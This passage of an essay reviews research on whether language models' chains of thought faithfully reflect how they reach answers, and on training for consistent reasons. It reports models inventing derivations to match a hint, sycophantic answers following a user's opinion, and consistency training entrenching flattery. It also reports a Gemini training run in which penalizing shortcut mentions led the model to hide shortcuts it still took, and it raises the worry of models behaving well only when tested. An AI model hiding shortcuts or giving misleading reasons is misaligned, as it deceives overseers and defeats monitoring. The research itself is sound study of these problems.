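The researchers ran this test on four kinds of model and three sets of questions. For 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the model and the set, they found an insertion that changed the answer but didn't appear in the explanation. They warn that these figures aren't an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only the words they managed to insert.

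Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like this one measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. The model would have passed if it had explained that the suit was black rather than blue, even if separate processes inside it had produced the answer and the explanation. The test can't distinguish such a model from one that reports its real reason. They conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

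Siegel, Heess and colleagues reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) that the test does reveal something about how the model reached its answer. Only the word "blue" changed, so the answer depends on that word in this context. We can learn this without inspecting the model's internals, and then check whether the explanation reports it.

Both points seem right, because they mostly concern different results of the test. An explanation that omits "blue" shows that the answer depended on something left out, while one that includes "blue" shows much less, since the model might have mentioned the word anyway. Even an omission isn't quite conclusive, because, as Atanasova and colleagues point out, an inserted word might only shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence. If "blue" shifted its focus to "tall", then "A man is not a tall person" would correctly describe the model's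 immediate reason. They suspect this is rare, but they didn't test it.

A model could also pass every time by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. They define a word's influence as the total shift in the model's probabilities when they insert it. If P(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* before the insertion and Q(*x*) the probability afterwards, the influence is

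½ × Σ |P(*x*) − Q(*x*)|

In one example, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, read that four horses were pulling a carriage and had to judge the statement that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "left open" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, an influence of 0.70. After answering, the model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which counts as a mention. The final score is the correlation between influence and mention over many insertions.

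| Task | Influential words left out (original test) | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The explanations for the common-sense questions did best on the original test and worst on the new one. They tended to be wordy and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned both influential and irrelevant words. Similarly, a justification that listed every fact in the county's request would mention the budget shortfall, but the engineer couldn't tell from it that the shortfall had determined the answer.

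Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results for the same model often conflicted. They proposed a measure that compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that scores each part of the input by the average difference it makes when added to various combinations of the other parts.

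Suppose the system recommends postponing with probability 0.2 when the request mentions neither traffic nor the budget, 0.4 when it mentions only traffic, 0.8 when it mentions only the budget, and 0.9 when it mentions both. Mentioning traffic raises the probability by 0.2 if the budget is absent and by 0.1 if it is present, so traffic's contribution is the average, 0.15. The budget's contribution is the average of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.55. If the wording of the justification depends mostly on traffic, the justification scores badly, because the answer depends mostly on the budget. Parcalabescu and Frank call this only a measure of self-consistency, because the same parts of the input could influence the answer and the explanation in different ways.

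### A path through the reasoning and a shortcut around it

Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects what the answer depended on, from causal faithfulness, where the answer also depends on the written text. A post-hoc explanation can have only explanatory faithfulness because the model writes it after answering, whereas a chain of thought may also have causal faithfulness.

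Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw this as two routes from the prompt to the answer. One passes through the written reasoning:

prompt → chain of thought → answer

The other is a shortcut around it:

prompt → answer

Both can operate at once. Jia and colleagues set three conditions for reasoning that carries the answer, writing P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. A chain of thought is sufficient if

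H(A | C) is low

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer after reading the chain of thought. Entropy is 0 if the reader is certain and 1 bit if postponing and inspecting seem equally likely. A few general remarks about traffic and corrosion would be insufficient, because a reader couldn't tell which recommendation followed. A chain of thought is complete if

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

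A chain of thought is complete if someone who has read it learns almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. If the stated reasons were evenly balanced, but anyone who also saw the budget shortfall in the prompt could predict the advice, the reasons would be incomplete. A chain of thought is necessary if the answer causally depends on it. If the engineer edited the reasons to say that the lorries were back and the loads had risen, and the system still recommended postponing, the reasons would appear unnecessary.

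Jia and colleagues call these properties logically independent, but by their definitions completeness partly follows from sufficiency. The information that the prompt adds can't exceed the uncertainty that the chain of thought leaves:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C)

A chain of thought is complete in this sense if it leaves no doubt about the answer, whether or not it discloses what caused that answer. One that ends "so the inspection can wait" could therefore pass both tests even if the budget alone led the system to that conclusion.

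Testing whether an answer needed the written reasoning requires changing that reasoning, and the result can be hard to interpret. In one of several such tests they devised in 2023, Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in chains of thought. In a simplified example from Parcalabescu and Frank, someone changes the step "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still gives 6 as its final answer. The model may have ignored its written reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful person would. Siegel and colleagues note that the text could be essential to the answer and still mislead readers, because a model might use words differently from people.

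Jia and colleagues estimated how necessary a model's chain of thought was to its answer in two ways. First, they blocked the model's access to its chain of thought while it produced the answer and measured how far its probabilities shifted. Second, they used gradients, which estimate how much a slight change to the model's internal representation of each token would affect the answer. They compared two models on hard science questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also depended more on its reasoning than DeepSeek did by the gradient measure, but less by the blocking measure.

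This is weak support for the gradient measure. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time.

### A model that skips its middle step

In a large model, it's hard to know what the right reasoning would look like inside. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided this by training very small language models from scratch on arithmetic. Each example contains a problem, one step of reasoning and an answer, and every number is a remainder after division by 97:

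2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

(The last number is 96 because −1 is one less than 97 − 97, and 96 is one less than 97.)

A model asked to compute 2 × 9 − 19 may write 18 − 19 as a middle step and then answer −1. It can get the −1 from that step, which the researchers call stepwise reasoning, or by recomputing the original problem, which they call skip-step reasoning. The written chain is the same either way, and it's correct and consistent. To tell the two apart, the researchers replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. If 18 becomes 50, a stepwise model answers 31 and a skip-step model still answers −1.

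The method a model learned depended on errors in its training data. The researchers corrupted some of the problems and some of the middle steps but kept the original correct answers. Models learned to reason stepwise when few middle steps contained errors, and even when the data had no errors and skipping the middle step would have worked just as well. The researchers suggest that training favours the simpler rule, since computing the answer takes one operation from the middle step and two from the original problem. In support of this, when problems had a third operation, it took more errors for models to start skipping.

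Above a certain error rate, the models switched to skipping the middle step. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps, a model reasoned step by step early in training. It then became very uncertain whenever the problem and the middle step disagreed, and finally learned to skip the middle step and rely on the problem, which was wrong less often.

The switch left some evidence in the text. When a skipping model wrote a wrong middle step, it often still gave the right answer, which someone who read many of its chains could notice. But if the model had learned to match the error rate in its training data, about nine in ten of its middle steps would still be right, and a reader who saw one chain with a correct middle step would find nothing wrong with it.

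Human writing also contains faulty working followed by correct answers, so large language models might learn to skip in the same way. The experiment can't show that they do, because its models had only three layers (successive stages of computation) and learned a single task.

### Doing one sum and describing another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, computes its answers. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that seems to represent something. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the Anthropic cases, in which the model added 36 and 59. The model used several features in parallel. Some worked like entries in a look-up table, including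 one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others calculated. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one.

That explanation would pass a logic solver's check. Six plus nine is 15, so you write 5 and carry 1, and three plus five plus one is 9, which gives 95. But it left out the look-up features the model used. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study made a similar mistake when they explained their choice by what would plausibly have caused it. The model gave this explanation after its answer, however, so the case doesn't show that a chain of thought written beforehand would be wrong in the same way.

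In another case from the same research, the model had to solve a trigonometry problem, and the prompt included a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. The internal analysis indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it would give 4. Most of the derivation could pass a step-by-step check, because the arithmetic after the invented value was correct.

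### Steps that look important and steps that are

A model may also reach its answer partway through its reasoning and keep writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning performative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites it as finding that models often continue long after they have settled on an answer.

Du and colleagues measured how much each step of a chain of thought mattered. They stopped the model after every step, let it finish 50 times from there, and calculated the proportion of runs that reached its original final answer. They defined a step's importance as the change it made in that proportion. In one geometry problem, the chain of thought included two checks in similar words. The proportion didn't change after a check for a mistake in setting up the problem, but it rose from about 52% to 94% after a check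 of point A's coordinates, which found a real error.

They applied this to 1,800 answers to 180 maths problems from each of three Qwen3 models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They counted a step as important if it clearly changed the proportion by more than ten percentage points. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps did.

Du and colleagues tested whether a reader could pick out those steps from the text. They first asked other language models to judge how important each step was. The best of these judges did better than chance, but far worse than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. The researchers then trained judges for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each judge rated most important. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of those steps really were important, about as high as the noise allowed, compared with only 8% to 16% when the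 answer was right. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to spot than insights. When the answer was wrong, the important step was also often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to look for.

A step that is unimportant in this sense may still be necessary. If a model would have carried out the same calculation however it continued, writing the calculation down doesn't change its chance of reaching the answer, even though it couldn't reach the answer without doing so. When the researchers let the smallest model think at length, the share of its answers that were already likely to be right at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But the model may still have needed the written steps, just as a pupil who always gets long division right still needs to write out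 the working.

The same method can show how a hint affects the reasoning. The researchers gave the smallest model 100 accounts of behaviour that most readers had judged wrong, and asked it for a verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its answers contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested that the person was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model gave that verdict 95% of the time, up from 37% without the hint. In most cases, then, the hint fixed the verdict so firmly that no step of the reasoning was likely to change it.

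### Do shared concepts drive the answer?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for the link between reasoning and answer in the models' internal states. They had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an internal state into many features, with only a few active at a time. They treated each feature as a concept and compared the concepts active in the two runs when the model answered.

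To test whether the shared concepts mattered, they removed them from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the model's answer:

Δ*p* = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

On a set of logic questions, the drop averaged 15 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 64 for Qwen3-8B. Removing the same number of other active features usually had much less effect, so the shared concepts seem to support the answer.

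The two runs generally shared many concepts, but the degree of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median drop, compared with 50% expected by chance. Someone who checked only that the reasoning involved the same concepts as the direct answer would therefore learn almost nothing about how strongly those concepts affected that answer.

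The drop doesn't show that the written reasoning produced the answer, because the direct run has no written reasoning. The researchers got similar results when they removed the shared concepts from the run with a chain of thought, but that left the text unchanged too. They also used only questions that the model answered the same way in both runs, so it could evidently reach those answers without written reasoning. A model that ignored its chain of thought entirely could still have a large Δ*p* if it used the same concepts in both runs. Δ*p* is better evidence that the two runs share a basis than that one step led to the next.

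### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues draw much of this evidence together and argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if each step affects the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, and the reasoning discloses all the critical causes and is sound. The last condition is odd, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would be faithful but unsound, and they acknowledge that a model may reason badly.

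They expect unfaithfulness to be common because of how language models work. A model computes many things in parallel, while text presents one thing at a time. The model can also have several routes to the same answer. It might find the square root of 144 by remembering that 12 × 12 = 144, by calculating, or by recognising a familiar problem, and if an experimenter blocks one route, another can take over. This explains why deleting a step often leaves the answer unchanged, but it also makes the unchanged answer weaker evidence that the model didn't use the step. If either of two routes was enough, the stated one may still have contributed to the answer.

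Barez and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, using GPT-4o to sort them from excerpts. They estimate that 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of 35 papers on medicine. This suggests the assumption is widespread, but the survey didn't measure how often it is false.

Critics object mainly to treating an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a readable explanation has to leave things out, and METR found that chains of thought were informative when models could not use a clue without them. Barez and colleagues accept much of this. They don't require a chain of thought to report every internal computation, they describe some unfaithful ones as incomplete rather than false, and they think the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer on hard tasks. They also recommend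 that people keep using chains of thought to monitor models. The remaining dispute is over how much to trust the text before anyone has tested it. Asking for the test first seems reasonable for a medical diagnosis or a judgment about an ageing bridge, particularly when a simple fact could have determined the model's answer.

### How much can researchers see inside?

Evidence from inside the model doesn't settle these disputes, because it needs interpreting too. Siegel and colleagues cite contrast-consistent search, which often picked out features unrelated to what a model knows. They think a robust test of faithfulness may have to combine internal methods with changes to the input.

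The sparse autoencoder study has similar difficulties. On the logic questions, the drop for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 15 points across the model's layers but reached 35 in one of them, so the result depends heavily on which layer is examined. Some of the "concepts" may also have little to do with the question. When the researchers excluded features that were active on nearly every question, the effect fell to 30% of its original size for Llama but didn't fall for the Qwen3 models. Llama may have relied partly on features that represent the multiple-choice format.

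The researchers also used an automated system to describe the features in words. For a question about Chinese folk art, the descriptions included Chinese names written in the Roman alphabet and the style of examination papers. It isn't obvious why either would be a reason to answer that folk culture needs protection. Features with a large effect on the answer didn't always appear in the chain of thought. But if a feature's description is wrong, a reader could easily miss the feature in the chain of thought or think it appears when it doesn't.

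Different measures of faithfulness also agree poorly. In a small comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Δ*p* correlated at only about 0.10 with tests that edit the chain of thought, and 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. The researchers see this as a sign that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. They may, but without ground truth for what a large model is doing, it's hard to rule out that some of the tests measure very little.

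Nearly all the measurements also come from small models. The largest model in the autoencoder study had 9 billion parameters, and the largest in Du and colleagues' measurements of individual steps had 8 billion. Barez and colleagues note that the most detailed internal methods scale poorly, while less demanding ones often show only correlations. Siegel and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may be able to solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would leave less text to check.

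## What happens when models are trained to give consistent reasons?

Developers usually train a language model by rewarding individual answers, without comparing them with its answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this lets faults such as flattery and self-contradiction persist, because each answer can look reasonable on its own. They propose also scoring answers in groups and training models to raise the group scores, so that consistency checks would be used in training as well as testing.

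### Scoring answers in groups

Suppose an engineer asks twice whether the bridge inspection can safely wait, and only one of the requests mentions the budget shortfall. The shortfall has no bearing on safety, so the two answers should match. Pres and colleagues write rules like this as a scoring function over questions *x* and answers *y*:

φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = 𝟙{R(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) → S(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)} − 1

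R is a relation among the questions, and S is the relation their answers should have when R holds. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for a violation. In the example, R means that the requests differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, and S means that the answers agree. If the two questions contradict each other, S instead means that the answers do too.

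One way to train on this is to maximize

L + λ × (average φ)

where L is the usual measure of how good the answers are and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The system could become consistent, and score 0, by recommending either the inspection in both cases or postponement in both. L is supposed to settle which, but it relies on answers that somebody can grade, and the county can't grade this one.

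Pres and colleagues distinguish rules that compare answers with one another from rules that compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour. Calibration is an example of the second kind. It compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right, so scoring it requires ground truth. Training can make a model's description and behaviour match better by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to fit it.

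Their rule for faithful reasoning is of the second kind. A tester reads the chain of thought for a prompt *p*, changes something that the reasoning treats as decisive to make a new prompt *p*′, and collects the model's new answer. In words, the score is

φ = 𝟙{the answers to *p* and *p*′ both fit the reasoning given for *p*} − 1

If the system says it recommends postponing the inspection because traffic is lighter, the tester returns the lorries to the scenario and asks again. The system scores 0 if it now recommends inspecting and −1 if it still recommends postponing. This score serves as a training reward, but the tester changes only the factors that the system's reasoning mentions. A system might postpone only when traffic is light and money is short. It would recommend inspecting once the lorries returned, and so score 0 without mentioning the budget.

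The paper argues for a research programme and doesn't report any training runs. Pres and colleagues accept several objections to the programme. A model could become so cautious that it never contradicts itself, for instance by answering every question about bridges with "it depends". To prevent this, they would combine the consistency score with rewards for helpful and specific answers, or limit how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. Training for consistency could also make a model too rigid for tasks where the answer should vary with context, and they leave open how often that would happen. If people do the scoring, the model may learn to give reasons that sound plausible to them.

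They also discuss the deeper worry that a model under strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere may develop a stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. This seems too hopeful because it assumes that the training has worked, which would be hard to establish if the model behaves well only when tested.

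### Reasons that let a reader predict the next answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried something close to the rule for faithful reasoning. They rewarded a model's reasoning for its simulatability, which is how well someone who has read the reasoning can predict the model's answers to altered questions.

As in the hint experiments, the model answers each question with and without a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It gets up to ten attempts to write reasoning that leads the simulator to the correct prediction. Training makes the successful reasoning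 more probable and the failed reasoning less probable. It doesn't penalize the model for following the cue.

In one example, the question was whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat a donut that her husband was saving for the morning. The prompt ended with the user's opinion that the answer was no. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b answered no, but without that last line it answered yes. Before training, its reasoning included the user's opinion and then a separate argument that eating the donut was rude but probably acceptable. A reader of this reasoning would have expected the model to answer no even without the user's opinion. Hase and Potts write that the reasoning didn't mention the opinion, but the output they print does.

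After training, the model reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, so it would answer yes. It then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The answer was as sycophantic as before, but a reader can now predict what the model would have answered if the user had given no opinion.

A model could try to earn this reward by always saying that a cue influenced its answer, but that would mislead the simulator whenever the cue had made no difference. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of cue-driven answers before training and 87% after, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine these measures in a score, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of unaffected answers that the simulator correctly identifies as unaffected. Training raised this score by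 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. Prompting for faithful reasoning worked much less well. The best prompt, which described the test to the model, left Qwen3-235B about 25 points short of what training achieved.

The results were weaker when another model altered the questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four sets of questions, it improved just as much when the simulator couldn't read the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more predictable without its reasons becoming more informative. On a broad test of knowledge, accuracy didn't improve.

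Training also had little effect on the combined score for cues against an answer, such as a fake programmer's note marking one option as incorrect. That score rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. This is surprising because every question had only two options, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. The county's system might receive the budget shortfall as a note recommending delay or as a note advising against an inspection this year. A model trained this way could be much better at disclosing the first note.

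Before training, larger models weren't better at disclosing what influenced them. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, with about 4 and 235 billion parameters, both scored 35% on cues held out of training. After training, the small model scored 61% and the large one 70%, so size helped with learning to disclose. But the large model didn't clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter model, which disclosed more real influences but also claimed more false ones. Hase and Potts acknowledge that the cues are somewhat artificial and that training slightly lowered the models' accuracy, usually by one or two points.

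### A perfect match inside, the wrong explanation outside

Another approach is to train the model's internal states instead of its words. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had small models write an explanation followed by a claim that a program, the verifier, could check. They added a simple classifier to predict the verifier's result from the model's internal states as it processed the explanation, and trained the model to make that prediction easier. They tested this in five settings, with a different measure of success in each.

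| Setting | Measure | With this training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented states with fixed labels | Replacing the explanation's internal states changes the claim | 73–89% | 31% |
| Formal proofs | Classifier predicts whether the proof is valid | 100% | 51% |
| Positions in the game of Go | Classifier predicts the chance of winning, in ten bands | 81% | 25% |
| Computer code | Average match with the verifier on 12 properties | 98.6% | 28.6% |
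| Factual claims | Prediction changes to fit new evidence | 39% | 34% |

The first row is the best evidence that the internal states influenced the claim, although it comes from a toy task. The perfect score on proofs is weaker evidence. The sentences for valid and invalid proofs came from different pools, so the classifier that read them could succeed by learning what each sentence claimed, without any information about the proof. When the researchers paired a valid proof with a sentence falsely explaining why it fails, this classifier predicted failure.

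In the coding setting, the match was nearly perfect, but the explanations were usually wrong. One program sorted a list by repeatedly finding the smallest remaining item, which takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. The model labelled the running time correctly, but its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the running time as proportional to the length. In the examples the researchers reviewed, the explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for picking at random among the three options.

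Weighting the classifier's part of the training up to 10,000 times more heavily didn't improve the explanations. The classifier's errors had nearly vanished after one pass through the data, so the extra weight had almost nothing to multiply. More fundamentally, this part of the training never scored the words the model wrote.

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge a large caveat. They had trained the model to write explanations on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so it had learned to describe the wrong program. The experiment still shows that a model can represent the right facts while its explanation contradicts them, and that better internal representations don't fix this by themselves. But because of the mismatched training data, it doesn't show that training on internal states makes explanations worse. Ananthula and Kumarappan recommend having a program check what the model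 writes and rewarding the model accordingly.

### Rewarding steps that get somewhere

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles. Its method, SPRING, uses a solver during training to decide how much to reward each attempt, whereas VeriCoT uses one to check finished arguments. The model writes each step in both English and a formal language.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. The clues are that Alice owns the cat and Bob doesn't own the dog. "Bob owns the fish" is a valid step because the clues imply it, and it's novel because no earlier step does. "Carol doesn't own the fish" is also valid, but it isn't novel because it follows from the previous step and the rule that nobody shares a pet. "Carol owns the dog" is novel because it needs the clue about Alice. "Carol owns the fish" contradicts the clues.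 Without the test for novelty, a model could earn rewards by restating what it had already shown.

The total reward is

R = base + (0.5 + 0.5*a*) × process

base = 0.60*a* + 0.15*p* + 0.10*f*

process = 0.40*n* + 0.30*c* − 0.15*k*

Here *a* is the accuracy of the final answer, *p* is whether the solver can read the output, *f* is whether the format is right, *n* is novelty, *c* is whether the steps fit the final answer, and *k* measures contradictions. The process part counts only if the clues, as the model translated them, are consistent.

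If every term runs from 0 to 1, a right answer with perfect steps scores 0.85 + 0.70 = 1.55. A model that mistranslates a clue but then reasons perfectly to the wrong answer can still score 0.25 + (0.5 × 0.70) = 0.60. A right answer with no credit for the steps scores 0.85, so ground truth still counts most.

The table shows the percentage of grid puzzles that four models solved after different kinds of training. The middle column shows results for training that left out the reward for novelty but kept the reward for fitting the final answer and the penalty for contradictions.

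| Model | Mainly answers rewarded | Full reward without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

The full reward worked best for every model, but without the reward for novelty, three of the four did worse than with training that mainly rewarded answers. On law-school admission questions, the version without novelty did better than that simpler training for two models and worse for the other two. On puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, it did better for every model. So rewarding consistency without novelty can make results worse, but doesn't always.

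### Training can strengthen a fault

Developers often apply consistency training to a model's own outputs so they don't have to collect correct answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how this affects models that already have faults. They made 108 faulty models by training open-weight models to misbehave in known ways, applied seven consistency training methods, and measured each fault before and after.

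Two of the methods start with the model's response to a plain question, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and train the model to respond the same way when the user suggests a wrong answer. One matches the answers and the other matches the model's internal activations. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared.

| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
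|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training greatly reduced the first fault and usually increased the last. The 10-point increase could be due to chance, but the 18.8-point increase is unlikely to be. Only a quarter of the 174 runs on models that agreed with users' mistakes reduced the fault.

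Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each fault is. A model that exploits grading does so in many conflicting ways, so pressure to be consistent weakens them. Agreeing with the user is a simple policy that produces much the same response every time. Matching the model's plain answers doesn't help if those answers already contain the fault.

Choosing among several answers can also strengthen a fault. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and is always more confident when it does. If a developer samples three answers and trains the model on the most confident, that answer will be flattering unless all three are honest, so the share of flattering answers in the training data rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the honest answers were always more confident, the share would fall to 0.6³, or 22%. In practice, Africa and Mani found that scores like confidence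 were only weakly related to misbehaviour, so choosing the best-scoring answer can't explain most of the effects. They think most of the effects come simply from training the model on its own text. But such training without scoring or selection didn't increase agreement with users' mistakes, so the selection methods probably contributed to that fault.

Earlier studies found that this kind of training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain that those studies began with models whose plain answers were mostly sound, so making other answers match them helped. Similarly, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in Llama models that had only been pre-trained, but hardly changed it on average in versions already trained to follow instructions. The faults in the study were artificial, and language models judged many of the outputs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry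 over to commercial systems. Still, a developer can't assume that consistency training is safe without knowing which faults the model has.

### Penalizing the words

Google accidentally ran a more direct test of training that targets the text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

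If those signs are a fair count of shortcuts, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent at the start. By the end, there were 126 shortcuts for every 100 at the start, and about 46 of the 126 were silent. Anyone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model. However, in a comparable run where the process that assigned rewards no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

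### What a passed check is worth after training

Training a model to pass a check can leave unsound justifications almost as likely to pass as sound ones. Suppose half of a system's justifications are sound, and 90% of the sound ones pass a check, compared with 30% of the unsound ones. A justification that passes is then sound with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30), or 0.75. Now suppose the developer trains the system on this check until 99% of sound justifications and 90% of unsound ones pass, without making any more of them sound. The probability falls to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.90), or 0.52, so passing is now almost no evidence of soundness, since half of all the justifications are sound anyway. People often call this problem Goodhart's law.

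A reward is more vulnerable to this problem if the model can earn it by changing only its words. A model could avoid Google's accidental penalty just by not mentioning a shortcut. SPRING's reward is harder to earn with words alone because the steps have to follow from the clues, but they can still be a post-hoc explanation. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the reward depends on the model's answer to a different question. Better wording helps only if it leads the simulator to predict the answer the model actually gives, so this reward ties reasons to behaviour, at least for the kinds of change that the training covers.

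An engineer can protect a test by keeping some of its questions out of training. Hase and Potts did this with six of their cues, and gpt-oss-120b reached a combined score of 81% on them. This is good evidence that the model had learned to do more than repeat phrases about familiar cues. The held-out questions also need to be of a different kind from the training questions, because the same method barely improved disclosure of cues against an answer. For the bridge, the engineer could leave out of training a budget shortfall, a letter from a councillor who opposes the inspection, and a false report that another firm has already done it.

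## Do structured justifications help people catch errors?

Software can run most of the checks described so far, but an engineer still has to read the system's reasons and decide whether to postpone the inspection. A structured justification helps the county only if it makes her better at telling good advice from bad, not if she merely prefers it to plain text or trusts the advice more because of it.

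### The format people prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) measured preference, trust and judgement separately. They recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. Each person saw every problem in six formats. They planted errors in some of the solutions to one problem.

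| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
| Several chains of thought and a vote | 0% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
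| Template from similar problems | 14% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

The rate of false alarms, where someone reported an error in a correct solution, was 19.2% for the plan format and 7.7% for the plain chain of thought. The difference is only three responses, which could easily be chance. The count also includes answers of "I cannot determine", so some false alarms were only expressions of doubt. People liked the plan format best, but only by a small margin, with 13 choosing it and 11 choosing the plain chain of thought.

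The last column is stronger evidence. People noticed at least 92% of the planted errors in every format, but those who pointed to a particular step were right much more often with the plain chain of thought than with the plan. They were right nearly as often with the series of smaller questions as with the plain chain of thought, so structure itself doesn't make errors harder to locate. The high detection rates may be inflated for all six formats, because people who see six solutions to one problem can notice when one disagrees with the rest. The engineer would have only one justification, so couldn't make that comparison.

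Although people preferred the plan, they were slightly more willing to rely on the plain chain of thought (4.04 versus 3.88 on a five-point scale).

### When a diagram does better

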